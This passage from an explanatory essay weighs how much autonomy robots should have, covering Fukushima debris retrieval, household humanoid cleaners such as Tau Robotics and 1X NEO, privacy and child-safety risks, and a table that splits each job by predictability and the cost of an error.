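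During checks before installation, staff could not release the mechanism that holds one of the joints in position. TEPCO (2026) concluded that the joint's motor needed replacing, and in July it was reviewing the schedule for the repair and the third retrieval. The fault caused a delay, but it would have been far worse inside the reactor, where a jammed arm could block the opening and nobody could easily reach the motor.

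### Distrust is not evidence of failure

These delays came from problems with assembly, cameras and a motor, not from bad decisions by autonomous software. People controlled the retrievals, so the record at Fukushima doesn't show whether autonomy would work there.

Operators can still reasonably distrust software without evidence that it has failed. If a stuck arm could block the only route to the debris for months, an operator should want strong evidence before letting software choose the path. But years of teleoperation don't prove that software was tried and failed.

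Engineers could collect the missing evidence without letting the software control the arm in the real opening. While a person drives the arm, the software can propose each movement, and the engineers can record where its proposals differ from the person's movements and which were right. They can also let the software drive the arm in a full-size copy of the opening, with obstacles in unexpected places.

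Some nuclear work already suits autonomous robots because the surroundings are well known, even though the radiation may be dangerous. In 2024, the UK Atomic Energy Authority let a four-legged robot inspect parts of JET, a retired fusion reactor near Oxford, by itself for 35 days. The building was intact, engineers could map it, and staff could fetch the robot if it stopped. Watson and colleagues considered clear, well-lit storage ponds suitable for high autonomy, and these ponds have similar advantages.

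The balance at Fukushima may also change as the work becomes repetitive. Suppose each trip brought out 1 kg of debris. Removing 880 tonnes would take 880,000 trips, or 24 years at about 100 trips a day. Most of each trip would follow the same route through the same opening, so software could repeat a recorded path while sensors checked for unexpected contact. A person could then take over to choose and grasp a piece, since each grasp changes the pile.

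### Household humanoids and their remote operators

Homes vary more than surgical or nuclear settings, but many household errors do little harm. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a company betting on humanoid robots to clean cluttered, unpredictable homes where earlier automation struggled. So far, the robots on sale rely heavily on people.

Tau Robotics has started a cleaning service in San Francisco for selected applicants. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that the company usually sends two robots to do chores such as vacuuming, and that a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI.

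1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, and presents it as autonomous by default. According to The Robot Report, owners can schedule a remote operator to guide NEO through a chore it hasn't been trained to do, which also produces data to train it. OODAloop reported in August 2026 that 1X had not specified which functions would work fully autonomously at launch. Contrary Research's *1X* reports that the first deliveries to consumers have begun.

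| | Tau Robotics | 1X NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30 an hour | $20,000, or $499 a month |
| Who controls the robot | A remote person, with help from AI | Its own software, or a remote person at scheduled times |
| Outside reports | One customer was satisfied with the cleaning | Slow and error-prone in early demonstrations, with frequent remote control |

Little of the evidence comes from outside the companies. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, describes a San Francisco woman who tried Tau's robot and thought it did a solid job. The Wall Street Journal tested 1X's NEO before its release, and Boxmining reports that the robot did nothing autonomously in that demonstration. 1X has since announced a new model that it says copes with clutter and changing light. Neither company seems to have published how often its robots complete ordinary chores in customers' homes without help.

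Videos cannot replace such figures. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten popular videos from robot makers. Three stated that the robot was autonomous, one was partly labelled, five did not include this statement, and the tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. None indicated when a person was steering.

Prices are another reason to want autonomy. If Tau's $30 an hour covers both robots, the company has $15 an hour per robot to pay for the operator, the robot and its share of the journey. A NEO subscriber who used a remote operator for an hour a day would pay less than $17 an hour, which also has to cover the robot. Such prices probably make sense only if the companies expect each operator to look after several robots later, or if they value the training data.

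### Privacy, falls and children

A remote operator is a stranger who can see inside the home. 1X says operators need the owner's approval, see people only as blurred images and must keep the robot out of areas the owner has closed to it, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. These limits are useful, but blurring people does not hide letters, medicine bottles or conversations, and an operator tidying a desk needs to see what is on it.

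Loss of privacy is therefore one of the harms to count when comparing modes, and it depends on the room. An owner might accept a remote operator in the kitchen but refuse one in the bedroom, even if the robot then folded fewer clothes. Autonomy reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it, since an autonomous robot also carries cameras, and a company may store the recordings for training.

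An article in The Robot Report argues that 1X should embrace teleoperation and sell remote work, because a home is perhaps the worst possible environment for an early-stage robot. This is persuasive for difficult chores but less so for simple ones, where a robot can try several times and the owner may prefer a badly folded towel to having a remote operator look into their home.

Unsupervised movement brings physical risks. NEO is 5 ft 6 in tall and weighs 66 lb (30 kg), and independent demonstrations found problems with its balance, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot*. Its soft body would help in a light collision, but it could still seriously injure a toddler if it fell on one.

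Remote control cannot prevent most falls. A robot that loses its balance hits the floor in about a second, before an operator could see the problem and respond, so software has to keep it upright whether or not a person is controlling it. An attentive operator can keep the robot away from a child or a staircase, but an autonomous robot has to recognise those dangers itself. Switching a robot off in an emergency may make it collapse, so it needs a safer fallback, such as sitting down.

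Children make the problem harder because they may grab the robot, climb on it or run behind it. Yap (2026), in *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces*, reports concerns about privacy and about children and elderly people becoming emotionally attached to such robots. Evidence about physical contact is harder to find. Until makers publish tests of physical contact, a cautious owner would let the robot work alone only when no small children can reach it.

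NEO's scheduled operators do not solve this problem. An operator booked to help with the laundry on Tuesday isn't on call when a child runs into the kitchen on Monday, so the robot has to be safe by itself whenever it works alone.

### Dividing the job instead of choosing one mode

In all three settings, it is more useful to decide how much autonomy to allow for each part of the job than for the robot or the building as a whole. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

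| Part of the job | How predictable it is | What an error costs | Suitable mode for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling bone to an approved plan | Very | A badly fitting implant or an injury | Supervised autonomy |
| Keeping a surgical camera on the instruments | Fairly | A moment without a good view | Autonomy, with the surgeon present |
| Clipping and cutting a bile duct | Fairly | A permanent injury | The surgeon, with autonomy in animal trials |
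| Stopping unexpected bleeding | Hardly | Possibly the patient's life | The surgeon |
| Moving an arm along a tested route into a reactor | Very, until something shifts | A blocked opening | Supervised autonomy after tests in a copy |
| Grasping a piece of debris | Hardly | A stuck or damaged arm | Shared control or teleoperation |
| Folding laundry in an empty room | Hardly | A creased shirt | Autonomy |
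| Carrying a hot pan near a child | Hardly | A severe burn | No robot |

Laundry and the bile duct fit the original claim badly. Every heap of clothes is different, while the artery and duct are usually in roughly the same place, so predictability alone would favour more autonomy for the surgery than for the laundry. The cost of an error reverses that order. Suppose a robot spoils one shirt in five, at £0.20 each, and injures one duct in a thousand, at £30,000 each. The expected harm is £0.04 per shirt and £30 per duct, which is 750 times as much, even though the robot fails 200 times as often with the shirts.

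Predictability still matters because it affects how often errors occur and how well engineers can estimate them. Errors in milling bone are also serious, but a robot can do it because the surgeon can check the plan and the bone will still match it a few minutes later. Neither is true of the hot pan, and a remote operator would add delay without making the child more predictable.

Dividing a job also creates handovers, which can fail even when the person and the robot are both competent. With the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the left arm in a position that the control software could not move it from properly. The joint limits stopped the arm at once, so the rabbit was unharmed and the surgeon could finish the operation. A team that divides a job this way should therefore test each handover separately, starting from the awkward positions people will sometimes leave the robot in.
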